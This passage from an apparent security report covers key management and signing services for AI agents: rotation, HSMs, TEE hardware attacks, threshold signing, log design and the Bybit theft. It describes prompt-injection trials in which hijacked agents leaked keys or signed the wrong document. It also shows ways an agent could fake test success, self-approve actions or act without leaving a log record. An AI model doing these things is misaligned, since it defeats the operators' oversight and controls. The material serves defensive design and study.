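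While the key is in use, the operator can limit which programs may call it and how many signatures they get. The operator can also set an alert for unusual volume, so that someone investigates if an organisation that normally issues 40 grants a day issues 400.

Nelson recommends rotating (replacing) keys at least every 90 days and whenever the staff with access change. If a thief secretly copies a key at a random moment, a 90-day schedule makes the copy useless after 45 days on average. Rotation helps only if the thief can't copy the new key in the same way. In Nelson's design, grants signed with the old key stay valid until they expire, so verifiers must keep the old public key until then. Nelson also recommends recording each rotation in the log, which lets a verifier reject any old-key grant that entered the log after the rotation.

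PCM makes it awkward to rotate keys. A receiver is allowed to store only one Ed25519 key per log name, and the key that signed a message must also have signed its grants. If the operator changes the key under the same name, receivers reject all outstanding grants at once and people have to approve them again. The operator can instead start a second log under a new name and run both for a day while the old grants expire. Ghosh leaves a rotation schedule for the next draft.

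Revocation withdraws a key early, usually because someone lost or stole it. Nelson requires the key's owner to revoke all active grants immediately and to log those revocations before using a new key. But one passage in the draft requires the user to sign each revocation with the key that signed the grant, which is impossible if the only copy was on a lost device. Another passage lets the operator or a platform authority revoke grants, and verifiers need to support these revocations. A protocol could also let users sign a statement revoking the key itself when they first create the key, and store that statement offline. PGP users have long done this for email keys.

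Destroying a private key means deleting backups and machine snapshots as well as the main copy, and nobody can prove that no copy survives. Making verifiers stop accepting the matching public key for new records is therefore more reliable. The operator should still archive the public key, since auditors need it to check old records.

### Where to keep the private key

| Where the key is | To copy it, an attacker must | To misuse it in place, an attacker must |
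|---|---|---|
| A file the agent can read | get the agent to read the file out | get the agent to sign something with it |
| An operating-system key store | run a program that the store allows to read the key, or take over the system | run a program that the store allows to use the key |
| An HSM or cloud key service | break the device or the provider's security | control a program that may call it, or steal that program's login |
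| A TEE | exploit a flaw in the program or processor, or get physical access to the server | send the program a wrong request that it accepts |
| Shares held by several parties | steal the required number of shares | get the required number of holders to approve the same wrong request |

A file is the weakest place to keep a signing key because a hijacked agent can open it. Sambrook and Sovio cite a case from early 2026 in which instructions hidden in an email extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes. A software vault is better, but they point out that it still puts the key into a program's memory when the key is used, and someone who can read that memory can recover it.

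Operating-system stores, such as the macOS Keychain, encrypt keys on disk and control which programs may use them. This protects the keys well if a laptop is stolen, but less well if an agent running under the owner's account is hijacked, because the store may treat the agent's requests as the owner's. Some computers can also keep a key in a separate chip that never exports it, which brings their protection closer to that of an HSM.

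A cloud key service typically uses HSMs that the operator reaches over the network. The signing service needs a login to call the key service. If that login is in a file an agent can read, a hijacked agent can sign anything. This is still better than a stolen key, because the operator can cancel the login and the provider's log can record each use.

An HSM cannot check whether Alice approved the grant it is signing. It signs the bytes it receives from a program with a valid login. Nelson suggests that users keep their own keys in a FIDO2 authenticator, such as a phone or a USB security key. But most USB keys have no screen, so malware on Alice's laptop could show her a $200 grant while the device signs one for $12,000.

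### A hardware keystore that an agent can call

Sambrook and Sovio studied this problem for agents that sign documents and changes to software. Security engineers call it the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. Their design puts four layers of checks in front of the hardware:

1. Identity: the operator registers the agent and the keystore in advance, with the agent's public key and a list of the tools it may use. An unregistered agent can't open a session.
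2. Session: each conversation gets a short-lived session, using the one-time keys from SAGA. An encrypted token holds the agent's identity, its permitted tools, a limit on signatures, an expiry time and the user's exact request. The software fixes that request before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent can't change it.
3. Fixed rules: ordinary code checks the tool list and the signature limit. If the operator approved a document in advance, the code compares that document's SHA-256 digest with the digest of the one the agent wants to sign. The code also marks the session as tainted once the agent has fetched a web page.
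4. Judgement: a small language model compares the user's request with the tool, file name and file size, and returns "approve", "block" or "unsure". Unless the model blocks the request, a person must confirm it if the model is unsure, the session is tainted, or there is no digest approved in advance. If nobody answers in time, the software refuses.
5. Hardware: the device signs and returns only the signature.

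In the main test, three models had tasks such as reading and signing a contract, and the files contained hidden instructions from an attacker. Each model went through 12 scenarios four times, for 144 trials in all.

In 36 of the trials, the attacker tried to get the agent to read out a private key. This worked 8 times when the key was in an ordinary file and never when it was in the keystore, because there was no file to read. In the other 108, the attacker tried to get a signature on the wrong document. The key was in the keystore in all of these trials, but the agents still signed the wrong document 18 times with the other layers switched off, and never with all five layers on.

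The 18 wrong signatures show that hardware alone doesn't solve the problem. They are weak evidence of how often wrong signatures would occur in practice, because every model had instructions to follow all requests without refusing, and Sambrook and Sovio left out a fourth model that ignored almost all the attacks. The trials also used a software emulator as the keystore. A physical chip later passed the same functional tests, but Sambrook and Sovio did not repeat the attacks on it.

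The full design succeeded in these 108 trials because the operator had approved the right document in advance, so comparing digests was enough. The operator can't approve a document in advance when the agent has to write it, as when it fixes a bug. To test this case, Sambrook and Sovio put the attacker's instructions in a tool's description. Two of the models signed the wrong file in 56 of 60 trials without the protections, and in none when a person had to confirm. But no person took part, and the requests timed out. The result shows that the software waits for an answer, but it doesn't show whether a busy manager would give the right one.

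The language model in layer 4 was easy to fool. When the user had asked for `contract.txt`, the model stopped every attack that substituted `appendix_b.txt` but none of the 60 that substituted `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the model can save people some interruptions but should never be the only protection.

Signing with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, could also be too slow. In tests, one signature took about 350 milliseconds, or 1.4 seconds with the language model's check. When 20 agents shared the chip, the average wait rose to 31 seconds and 67 of 100 requests failed, mainly because sessions expired while requests waited. The chip handled at most about one request every two seconds.

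A PCM service that signs every message would need a dedicated HSM or a cloud service. The operator also has to check which algorithms the device supports. Sambrook and Sovio's software signs with RSA or P-256, so it couldn't hold PCM's Ed25519 key as it stands. Given the findings of December 2026, a new device should support ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, or at least accept an update that adds them.

### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

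A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides a key from the machine's owner by encrypting the program's memory. The processor uses a separate attestation key to sign an attestation, a report of which program is running. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that break these protections when the attacker has physical access to the server.

Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. They said the attack needs only limited access to a server's motherboard and leaves no trace. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, brief access is enough, and the likely attackers include rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians and law enforcement. Someone could also tamper with memory modules before delivery.

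A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The team extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Researchers from the same universities then extended the attack to DDR5, the newer type of server memory, under the name TEE.fail, whose cost and effects are covered in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. TEE.fail takes about three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

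| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | brief access to the motherboard | physical access to the server | physical access and control of the kernel |
| Cost of equipment | under €50 | under $1,000 | under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Effect | reads and changes memory protected by Intel SGX, and breaks attestation on AMD SEV | extracts the attestation key from Intel SGX | extracts keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and undermines attestation for Nvidia's AI chips |
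| Vendors' response | physical attacks are out of scope | physical attacks are out of scope | physical attacks are out of scope |

Intel (2025) does not plan to list the first two attacks as vulnerabilities because, as it said in 2021, its memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access. An optional feature on newer Xeon processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the third attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations.

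An attacker with a stolen attestation key could obtain an operator's signing key even if the operator's own servers are secure. Suppose an operator stores a signing key centrally and sends it to any machine that proves it is running the approved signing program in a TEE. An attacker could buy a server of an accepted type, extract its attestation key, and sign a false report that the approved program is running there. The operator's software would then send the attacker the signing key. Intel points out that cloud companies can identify the certificates of the machines they control, so the operator can refuse reports from any other machine.

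Nelson's stricter profile also depends on attestation. It ties each grant to a measurement, a SHA-256 hash that identifies the platform, the checking software and the model. Anyone who knows these inputs can compute the hash, so it proves nothing unless genuine hardware signs it. Nelson's software doesn't yet use hardware attestation, and its tests use a simulated one.

A TEE is still useful against remote attackers and other customers of the same cloud. It makes sense to run the signing program in a TEE and keep the key in an HSM, which is built to resist physical tampering.

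### Splitting a key between several holders

An operator can also divide a key so that no single holder has it. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of three holders can sign. Let d be the private number behind an Ed25519 public key. The operator picks a random number c and defines a line, with all arithmetic modulo the order L of the curve's base point B:

f(x) = d + c·x

The holders receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). It takes two of these points to find where the line crosses the axis. For example, d = 2f(1) − f(2).

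If the holders combined their shares to sign, the whole key would exist on one machine, and an attacker could copy it there. Threshold signing avoids this. An ordinary signature consists of R = r·B and S = r + k·d, where r is a secret number and k is the hash from the verification equation. Holders 1 and 2 can produce one as follows:

1. They choose secret numbers r₁ and r₂ and exchange r₁·B and r₂·B. The sum of these is R.
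2. Both compute k from R, the public key and the message.
3. Holder 1 sends r₁ + 2k·f(1), and holder 2 sends r₂ − k·f(2).
4. The sum is (r₁ + r₂) + k·(2f(1) − f(2)), which equals r + k·d.

The result is a normal Ed25519 signature, so verifiers need no changes. FROST, published by the Internet Research Task Force in 2024, adds protection against a holder who chooses their number dishonestly. Each holder must use a fresh random number for every signature instead of deriving it from the message, as ordinary Ed25519 does. Otherwise, a dishonest partner could ask the holder to sign the same message twice with a different R each time and work out the holder's share from the two answers.

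Suppose each share has a 1% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least two is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Now suppose that one administrator can reach all three machines, and that there is a 0.5% chance each year that this person turns dishonest or loses their login to an attacker. The total becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.0003) ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53%

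This is about 18 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the administrator. The operator would gain far more by giving the shares to separate administrators than by adding a fourth and fifth share.

Thefts also add up over time. If the shares stay the same for five years, the chance that a thief collects two of them is about 0.70%, even with separate administrators. Holders can replace their shares every year with points on a new line that crosses the axis at the same d, so the public key stays the same. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, which reduces the five-year risk to about 0.15%.

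Splitting a key doesn't prevent misuse if the holders sign whatever the service sends them. Each holder has to check the request independently, ideally with different software. For a grant, holder 2 could confirm Alice's approval with her directly instead of relying on the signing service's database.

### Separate keys for separate purposes

PCM signs messages, grants and checkpoints with the same log key, so anyone who copies that key can forge all three, as Ghosh acknowledges. The thief could send requests as any agent in the log, sign grants in any person's name with any expiry date, and sign checkpoints over invented records. Type tags don't prevent this, because the thief can add whichever tag a forgery needs. Ghosh lists a separate key for messages and grants as a change for the next draft.

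A fuller separation might look like this:

| Key | How often it signs | What a thief could forge with it | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message key | constantly | requests that fit existing grants | an HSM or cloud key service |
| Grant key | after each approval | new permissions | an HSM with a separate login, or shares |
| Checkpoint key | every few seconds | a false history, unless receivers require witnesses | an HSM on another machine |
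| Root key | a few times a year | a list of false keys for the other three jobs | offline, in shares |

This helps only if the keys are in different places. If they are all in one file, or one login can use them all, a thief who gets that file or login can use the whole set. PCM users can already partly separate their keys by keeping the optional SLH-DSA checkpoint key on a different machine.

Wang and colleagues' self-driving car design uses one offline computer to sign the driving rules and another to sign the module that enforces them. Both stay switched off except during signing, and the keys are stored on USB devices with cryptographic chips. This arrangement suits a root key but would be far too slow for a service that signs every message.

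Sambrook and Sovio give another reason why people and agents need different keys. A programmer's own tools may call the signing hardware directly, without the checks in the first four layers. If the agent's key is available that way on a machine where the agent can run commands, the agent can skip the checks too.

Verifiers also have to enforce the separation. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the US government links to China, used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens. Microsoft used the key to sign tokens for personal accounts, but the forged tokens also worked for organisations' accounts. The group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

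Attackers were able to use a key for personal accounts to open government mailboxes because Microsoft had published the keys for personal and business accounts in one list, and its mail software checked that a token had a valid signature but not that the key was the right kind for the account. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in 2021. But the company stopped rotating these keys manually that year after an outage, and nothing alerted staff that an old key was still valid. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key. Microsoft has since moved such keys into HSMs with automatic rotation.

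Either checking the stolen key's purpose or rotating it on schedule would have kept it from opening those mailboxes in 2023, however the group got it. An agent's verifier should therefore store each public key with its owner, its algorithm, the kinds of object it may sign, and the date by which it must be replaced. It should also record the key's environment, because a production system that accepts a test key has likewise failed to check the key's purpose.

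### Why a key inside a record proves nothing

Suppose an attacker generates a new key pair and writes a grant in which Alice allows refunds of up to $12,000. The attacker includes the new public key in the grant, labels it as Alice's, and signs the grant with the matching private key. A verifier that takes the key from the grant will find the signature valid, but this proves only that whoever wrote the grant had some key.

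Farley argues that a signature checked only against a key inside the same record is worse than none, because it gives false assurance. A public test of an earlier version of the draft exposed this weakness, and verifiers must now refuse a key inside a record unless an independent source confirms it. A program may offer an option to accept unconfirmed keys while users migrate, but the option must be off by default and show a warning.

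Nelson's format requires every grant to include the user's public key. This is safe if the verifier compares that key with one it obtained for the user from another source. The included key can then help the verifier find the user's entry in its list of trusted keys. A programmer could easily leave out the comparison, and every genuine grant would still pass. A test suite should include a forged grant that contains an unknown public key and a signature that is valid under that key.

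A signer can also fake the outside claims that Farley lets a record include. The signer could make a second key, say that it belongs to a fund administrator, and sign the claim with it. To catch this, the verifier has to know from another source that the second key belongs to someone the signer doesn't control, because the two keys would differ even if the signer had made both.

### Where trust anchors come from, and who can change them

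Farley lists acceptable outside sources for a public key. They differ mainly in who could replace the key with a false one:

| Source of the key | Who can change it | Works offline? |
|---|---|---|
| A key list at a web address that TLS protects | whoever controls the website or its domain, or a certificate authority that vouches for an impostor | only with a saved copy |
| A key list at an address that a signed DNS record confirms | whoever controls the website, or the domain's DNS records and signing keys | only with a saved copy |
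| A DID document, which lists the keys for a decentralised identifier | depends on the type of identifier | depends on the type |
| The verifier's own configuration | anyone who can edit it | yes |

A `did:key`, one type of decentralised identifier, encodes the public key, so nobody can change the key behind it. The verifier still needs a reliable way to learn that this identifier is Alice's.

Farley prefers the web list when several sources are available. This suits an auditor who reads records from hundreds of organisations, because their new keys arrive automatically. For agent B, which pays refunds for one shop, storing the key in B's own configuration is probably safer, because an attacker who took over the shop's website could not make B accept a false key. But someone has to update B by hand when the key changes, which delays replacing a stolen key. Farley also recommends that verifiers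 report where each key came from, so that a payment program can accept only stored keys.

Adding a false key to B's configuration has the same effect as stealing the signing service's key, and it may be much easier. An agent that can edit files on B's machine could do it with one command. The list of trusted keys therefore belongs in the trusted computing base, and agents should have no write access to it. It also makes sense to require two people for each change and to log every change on another machine.

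When there are too many verifiers to edit by hand, the operator can give them all the same root public key and use the matching private key to sign the current list of all other public keys. The list needs a version number, and verifiers should refuse any version older than the latest they have seen, so that an attacker can't bring back an old list that still includes a leaked key. An expiry date limits how long an attacker can hold back a new list. SLH-DSA is a good choice for a root key that may have to last a decade, and its slowness doesn't matter because the key signs only a few times a year.

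The root public key has to reach each verifier through a channel that an attacker is unlikely to control. It usually comes with the verifier's software, and an administrator can compare its digest with one that the operator reads over the phone. The software's supplier can replace the root key in any later update, so the key that signs those updates needs the same protection as the root key.

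## Building the service that decides what is signed and recorded

Even if an operator keeps every key safe, a valid signature shows only that the signing service signed the message. As Ghosh points out, a verifier can't check whether the service should have signed it. If the service mistakes agent A for agent B, or logs an approval that Alice never gave, the signature will still be valid and the record will still have a genuine proof. A receiver depends on the service's rules, the programs that send it information, and everyone who can change its code.

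### Fields that the agent must not control

An agent has to write part of each message, including the receiver, the request and the evidence for its claims. The receiver can check most of this. It can't check who connected to the signing service or when, so the service has to establish those facts itself. PCM divides the work like this:

| Field | Where it comes from | What agent A could do if it controlled the field |
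|---|---|---|
| Receiver, request, claims and evidence | the agent | make false claims, which the receiver checks |
| Sender | the agent, but the service refuses a name that doesn't match the connection | send requests as agent B |
| Time of the message | the service's clock | backdate a request to before its grant expired |
| Position and time of a log record | the service | make an approval seem to come before an action |
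| Source of a tool result | the service, based on the reporter's login | present its own report as independent |
| Approver's name | the service's settings, based on the approver's login | approve its own request |

The service recognises an agent by its connection, for example by the operating-system account that opened it. The service refuses to sign a draft message that already contains a time, nonce or signature. Refusing is safer than overwriting the agent's values, because a programmer who forgets to overwrite one field leaves the agent's value in place.

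PunkGo, the program that logs agents' actions on a personal computer, puts a control field in the payload, which agents can also write. When a person approves an action that PunkGo has held back, its core program (the kernel) resubmits the action with the marker `_hold_approved` in the payload. The marker turns off the approval check, so the kernel must remove it from anything an agent sends, or an agent could approve its own action by adding it. Zhang doesn't describe such a step. It would be better to keep the approval status in the kernel's own memory, where no message can set it.

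A signed field can also contain a value that the agent chose. Farley lets an agent label the records that belong to one round of a repeated task. The signature prevents anyone from changing the label later, but a malicious agent can choose a misleading one, so an auditor shouldn't use the label to decide which records to read.

PCM's strictest rules apply to new authority. The service issues the first grant in a chain only after a person listed in the settings as an approver has approved its exact terms. The approver can't be an agent, the person behind the requesting agent, or the one who would receive the grant. If no policy sends grant requests to a person, no grants can exist, so forgetting to set one blocks work instead of allowing too much authority.

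One approval should produce one grant, but in Ghosh's reference software an agent can repeat a grant request until the log contains a result for it, and so get several grants that differ only in their dates. The extra grants matter little in PCM, because its grants limit each request rather than the total. They would be a serious flaw in a protocol that allowed one payment per grant.

### Results from the agent and results from an executor

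When agent A wants to run a test suite, PCM works as follows:

1. A asks the service for permission. The service logs its decision, which is to allow the call, flag it, ask a person or deny it.
2. A separate program, the executor, runs the command and reports the result over its own authenticated connection.
3. The service logs the result and marks it T2, which means that someone other than the agent reported it. If A runs the command itself and reports the result, the service marks it T1.

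Only the service can write the part of the record that holds the mark, so A cannot change the mark by putting `"tier": "T2"` in the text of its own report.

The receiver then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is proven if a T2 result, or a record that only the service writes, supports it. It is unproven if there is no evidence or only the agent's own report. It fails if the evidence is invalid or doesn't support it. Ghosh wants receivers to treat an unproven claim as the sender's word and not act on it as fact. An honest agent without access to an executor can therefore still make claims.

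Even an honest T2 result can fail to show that any tests ran and passed. The command `pytest || true` reports success whether or not the tests pass, and an executor would truthfully log that it succeeded. PCM therefore accepts a claim about tests only if the command starts with one of 42 listed test programs and contains no characters that could join a second command to it. That still allows `go test -run NONE`, which selects no tests and succeeds. An agent may also be able to edit the settings file that controls what the test program runs. A receiver needs its own list of commands that it accepts as real tests.

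The executor also has to name tools correctly. PCM classifies each tool by looking up its name in a fixed table of 54 entries. If an executor logged a web request under the name `Bash`, which the table lists as a command-line tool, a successful request could pass as a successful test run. The specification forbids this, but a receiver can't yet choose which executors it trusts for which kinds of tool.

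Approvals need more than one record because agents name their own calls. To prove that Alice approved something, a PCM message must include her answer, the request she was answering, and the decision that identifies the tool. In Ghosh's first round of tests, receivers still had to check for themselves that the approved arguments matched the request. A receiver that relied on the overall verdict accepted a $5 approval as support for a $50 refund. Ghosh then moved the comparison into the verifier. This is safer than leaving the check to each application, since one will eventually omit it.

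### What the PCM benchmark tested

Ghosh's 926 benchmark messages came from real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals. The 712 false ones fall into 16 classes, such as invented events, another agent's records, replays and widened grants. Ghosh labelled each message according to what had happened, not what any verifier decided, and set four targets in advance:

| Target | Result | Met? |
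|---|---|---|
| Accept no false message | 10 of 712 accepted (1.4%) | no |
| Prove at least 99% of honest claims that have independent evidence | 76 of 78 (97.4%) | no |
| Leave every claim unproven if only the agent's own report supports it | 72 of 72 | yes |
| Get the same verdict from two separate verifiers | 926 of 926 | yes |

PCM rejected 626 of the false messages and marked 76 as unproven. A receiver that ignored the "unproven" label would have acted on 86 false messages instead of 10.

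All 10 accepted messages cited stale evidence. Five relied on an outdated test run, and five on the first version of a file that an agent had written twice. A receiver can refuse evidence that is older than a few minutes, or older than the last change it knows about. For files, it can do better by hashing its own copy, which rules out any later change.

The two honest claims that failed were about web pages that returned "not found". The agent had reached the server, as it claimed, but the executor logs every error reply as a failed call.

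Ghosh also modelled six existing protocols, and the models accepted between 504 and 712 of the false messages. The table compares PCM with three of these protocols: signed web requests with replay checks, SCITT's log receipts, and AP2, a standard for payment mandates.

| What was false | Messages | Signed web requests | SCITT | AP2 | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 192 | 192 | 182 | 146 | 0 |
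| The evidence | 265 | 265 | 113 | 208 | 0 |
| The authority | 90 | 90 | 90 | 21 | 0 |
| The delivery, such as a replay | 50 | 20 | 50 | 36 | 0 |
| The encoding | 96 | 96 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| The message signature or format | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, but the evidence was stale | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total accepted | 712 | 682 | 550 | 504 | 10 |

Each protocol catches the problem it was made for. AP2 caught most false claims of authority, but it wasn't designed to show whether a test suite had passed. The totals are therefore a poor ranking of the protocols, but they are good evidence that a receiver can't get PCM's guarantees from any of them. Ghosh built the models from the specifications and did not run the protocols' own software. The AP2 total may also make the protocol look better than it is, because its model rejected 63 messages only for lack of data. If the model had accepted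 them, its total would be 567.

Ghosh designed PCM, the benchmark and the models, so the choice of false messages matters a great deal. A script generated them, and no independent attacker looked for new kinds. Ghosh fixed PCM after the first round, when it accepted 23 of 687 false messages (3.3%). That earlier rate is probably a better guide to how PCM would handle kinds Ghosh hadn't seen. The signing service and the executor ran inside the test program on one Mac, so the benchmark did not test whether an agent could break into either.

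### A decision is not an execution

An "allow" record shows that the service gave permission. Farley warns verifiers not to take it as evidence that the tool ran, let alone succeeded. It is also a mistake to conclude that nothing happened because no result is on record.

Suppose the service allows a $120 refund at 14:00. Agent B sends the payment instruction, but the connection fails before the payment company replies. The log now contains the decision but no result, and the customer may or may not have the money. If B assumes the payment failed and tries again, the shop may refund the customer twice.

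A protocol should therefore use two records, one before the action and one after it, and the second should include the identifier of the first. An auditor can then read the log like this:

| Decision | Result | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| allow | success | the executor reported success |
| allow | failure | the executor reported failure, though a payment may still have gone through |
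| allow | none | unknown, so ask the payment company |
| deny | none | the service refused, though the action may have happened some other way |
| none | success | something bypassed the check, or the log lost a record |

The service should write its decision to disk before it sends the answer, so that a crash can't leave an action unrecorded. A crash can still leave a recorded decision with no result, but someone can investigate that.

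Farley requires a separate record for the result, but none of the draft's six record types is for a finished tool call. Verifiers are supposed to recognise such a record by two optional fields, which give the duration of the call and the state of the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent runs). But another part of the draft defines the sandbox field as the state at the time of the decision. Adding an "execution" record type would avoid the confusion.

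A bigger problem in PunkGo is that agents report commands only after running them, so the kernel's permission check comes too late. If an agent lacked permission, the kernel rejects the report and logs nothing, although the command has already run. Human approval also comes too late, because the kernel completes a submission only after receiving the command's exit code. PunkGo can therefore record commands but can't prevent them. An operator who wants to prevent commands needs an executor that waits for the decision before running them.

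### Actions that leave no record

No log can prove that an agent took no actions beyond those recorded. Suppose an agent finds a password for the payment company in an old file and issues a refund without contacting the signing service. The log will be byte-for-byte identical to the log of a day on which the agent did nothing, so no check that uses only the log can distinguish the two days.

A receiver sees even less than the log contains, because a PCM sender chooses which records to attach. Ghosh has designed a partial remedy for a later version. The service would add the sender's latest record number to each message, and the sender would have to attach every record from the cited event up to that number. An agent could no longer cite a passing test and leave out the failure that followed. Each extra record would add about a kilobyte, so the remedy suits recent events better than old ones.

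To find missing records, an auditor has to compare the log with something outside it. The coverage ratio that Brömme proposes, C = M / N, puts a number on the comparison. Suppose the payment company's monthly statement lists 40 refunds, so N = 40. The shop's log has 41 valid refund records, but three are duplicates from repeated submissions. Brömme counts each event once, so M = 38 and

C = 38 / 40 = 95%

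If the auditor took N from the log, C would be 100% however many refunds were missing.

The auditor should also list the missing items, because every item counts equally in the ratio. If the 38 recorded refunds were for $50 each and the other two were for $5,000 each, the log would cover 95% of the refunds but only 16% of the money. If there is no statement, Brömme suggests taking N from a written capture policy or from the rules of a gateway that every call passes through. This works only if the people who run the agents can't quietly change those rules.

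The log should also record refusals. Zhang tested PunkGo with 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions. The kernel recorded the 15 permitted actions and kept no record of the other five. By Zhang's own description, the kernel checks permissions before it deducts anything from the agent's budget, so a forbidden attempt uses none of it. This contradicts Zhang's defence of the choice, which is that every attempt uses up some of the budget and so limits how long the agent can probe for weaknesses. A hijacked agent could try thousands of forbidden targets without leaving evidence. PCM logs denials, which is the better choice. A service can limit the volume by combining repeated refusals into one record with a count.

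### Where to run the service, and how large to make it

The service protects nothing if the agent can change it. The main options differ in what an attacker who controls the agent would still have to do:

| Where the service runs | What a hijacked agent needs to take it over | Who else could take it over |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | nothing more | anyone who can change the agent |
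| Same machine, separate user account | a flaw in the service or the operating system | the machine's administrator |
| Separate machine | a flaw in the service's network interface, or an administrator's login | the operator's staff |
| Separate organisation | the same | that organisation's staff |

The service needs at least its own user account. For payments, a separate machine is worth the small delay it adds. Having a separate organisation run the service makes sense when outsiders have to trust the records even if they distrust the operator, but that organisation may see confidential data, and an outage there stops the agents.

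Separate machines help little if the same team manages both. Brömme recommends that the people who run the agents do not also control the log, the keys and the audit. A small company can approximate this by giving an outside maintainer one set of keys, or an outside auditor a read-only copy of the log.

A small service is easier to check. PCM's service only makes decisions, writes records, signs messages, issues grants and supplies evidence. It leaves receivers to check whether the claims in a message are true. Receivers also repeat some of the service's checks. Ghosh simulated a faulty service by signing 11 improper grants with the real key, and the verifiers rejected all of them. But a receiver can't recheck whether Alice gave her approval, because only the service communicated with her.

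PunkGo is a compact service that runs on ordinary hardware. Its "kernel" is a normal program rather than part of the operating system, so Zhang has to assume that no attacker has full control of the machine. Zhang wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents common memory errors, and used none of the language's "unsafe" exceptions in the core code. Zhang sketches arguments for its correctness, but no proof-checking program has verified them.

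On a desktop computer, the kernel typically took 0.7 milliseconds to record a read and about 1.3 milliseconds for anything else. It handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for a personal agent. The growth of the log is more worrying, because the kernel loads the digests of all earlier records each time it adds one. Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 records because it took too long, and an agent that performs 1,000 actions a day would reach that size in 100 days. Zhang knows how to fix this, and it would be better to wait for the fix before using the program.

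### Enforcing a decision that an agent might ignore

A hijacked agent can ask the service for permission, receive a refusal and carry on regardless. Nelson (2026), in *Agent Delegation Receipts*, combines three layers to prevent this:

- A receipt, which is Nelson's word for a grant, states what the user has authorised.
- A trusted execution environment (TEE) shows which checking program and which AI model are running.
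- A small program inside the Linux kernel checks a signed token whenever the agent opens a file, connects to a network or starts another program. It blocks anything that the token doesn't cover.

Nelson considers the design complete only with the receipt, the TEE and the operating-system check, although a less strict profile lets operators leave out the TEE. The receipt supplies the limits that the operating system enforces. Without the TEE, someone could replace the checking program or the model, and without the operating-system check, the agent could ignore the answer it received.

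The operating-system check is strong but coarse. It can stop an agent from connecting to any server except the payment company's, but it can't distinguish an encrypted request for $120 from one for $12,000. Zhang adds that programs that run this check must finish within a limited number of steps, so they can't wait for a person's answer. A gateway that holds the payment password and keeps it from the agent has to check the amount.

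Nelson states that ordinary programs, including a hijacked agent, can't turn off the check. An administrator usually can, so the agent must not run with administrator rights. An operator should also make sure the TEE's measurement includes the Linux kernel and the small program inside it, or someone could replace either one without changing the measurement.

In June 2026 Nelson's software was still an early prototype with mock attestation. Its 1,305 passing tests are evidence that the checking logic works as Nelson intended, but they do not show whether the three layers work together on a real machine.

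### Checking the service's own code

An operator may run the wrong program even if the service is in the right place. Together, three practices connect the code people have read to the running program.

In a code review, at least one person other than the author reads each change before it goes into use. Reviewers of a signing service should check most carefully the code that identifies callers and any code path that could produce a signature without a decision. They should also review changes to the settings. In PCM, the settings determine which login belongs to Alice, so one edited line could make an attacker's approvals count as hers.

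Reviewing source code does not detect tampering that happens while the code is compiled into the program that computers run. In 2020, attackers had malware on a build server at SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. The malware replaced one source file during compilation and put the original back afterwards, so nobody could have found the change by reviewing the stored source code. SolarWinds signed the resulting update, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it.

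Reproducible builds make it easier to detect tampering during compilation. The developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as dates, folder names and the order of files, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same bytes. If two independent parties publish the same digest for the finished program, an attacker would have had to tamper with both builds to alter it during compilation. Comparing digests would not reveal a flaw in the source code or in a compiler that both parties use.

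Attestation covers the last step, in which a verifier compares the digest in the processor's signed report with the one from the independent builds. A match shows that the machine started the reviewed program, provided the attacker hasn't broken the hardware. Like the startup check in the self-driving car, attestation can't detect a later exploit. The measurement should also include the settings, since the reviewed program with the wrong list of approvers is as dangerous as a modified one.

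### What Bybit's signers saw

People can still approve the wrong thing when all these measures work. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required signatures from several people, who signed with hardware devices that never revealed their keys.

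The signers used a web page run by Safe, the company behind the wallet software. According to the investigators, attackers had taken over the computer of a Safe developer and used that access to change the page's code. The theft then went as follows:

1. Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer to a wallet for daily use.
2. The page displayed the transfer they expected but sent a different transaction to their signing devices.
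3. The devices did not show the transaction in a form that people could easily read, and the signers approved it.
4. The transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet, and the attackers used the new program to empty it.

The changed code acted only on the wallets the attackers had chosen, so other customers noticed nothing. The attackers restored the original page minutes after the theft.

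Nobody stole a key or forged a signature, and the wallet correctly checked that enough authorised people had signed. Requiring several signers didn't help because they all relied on the same page. The page was part of the trusted computing base, although the wallet was designed to rely on the signatures for protection.

An agent's signing service has the same weak point wherever Alice reads a request and clicks "approve". Her approval record in PCM identifies the call that the service asked about, but it can't show what was on her screen. A designer can reduce the risk in several ways:

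- The service creates the text that Alice reads from the exact bytes it will sign.
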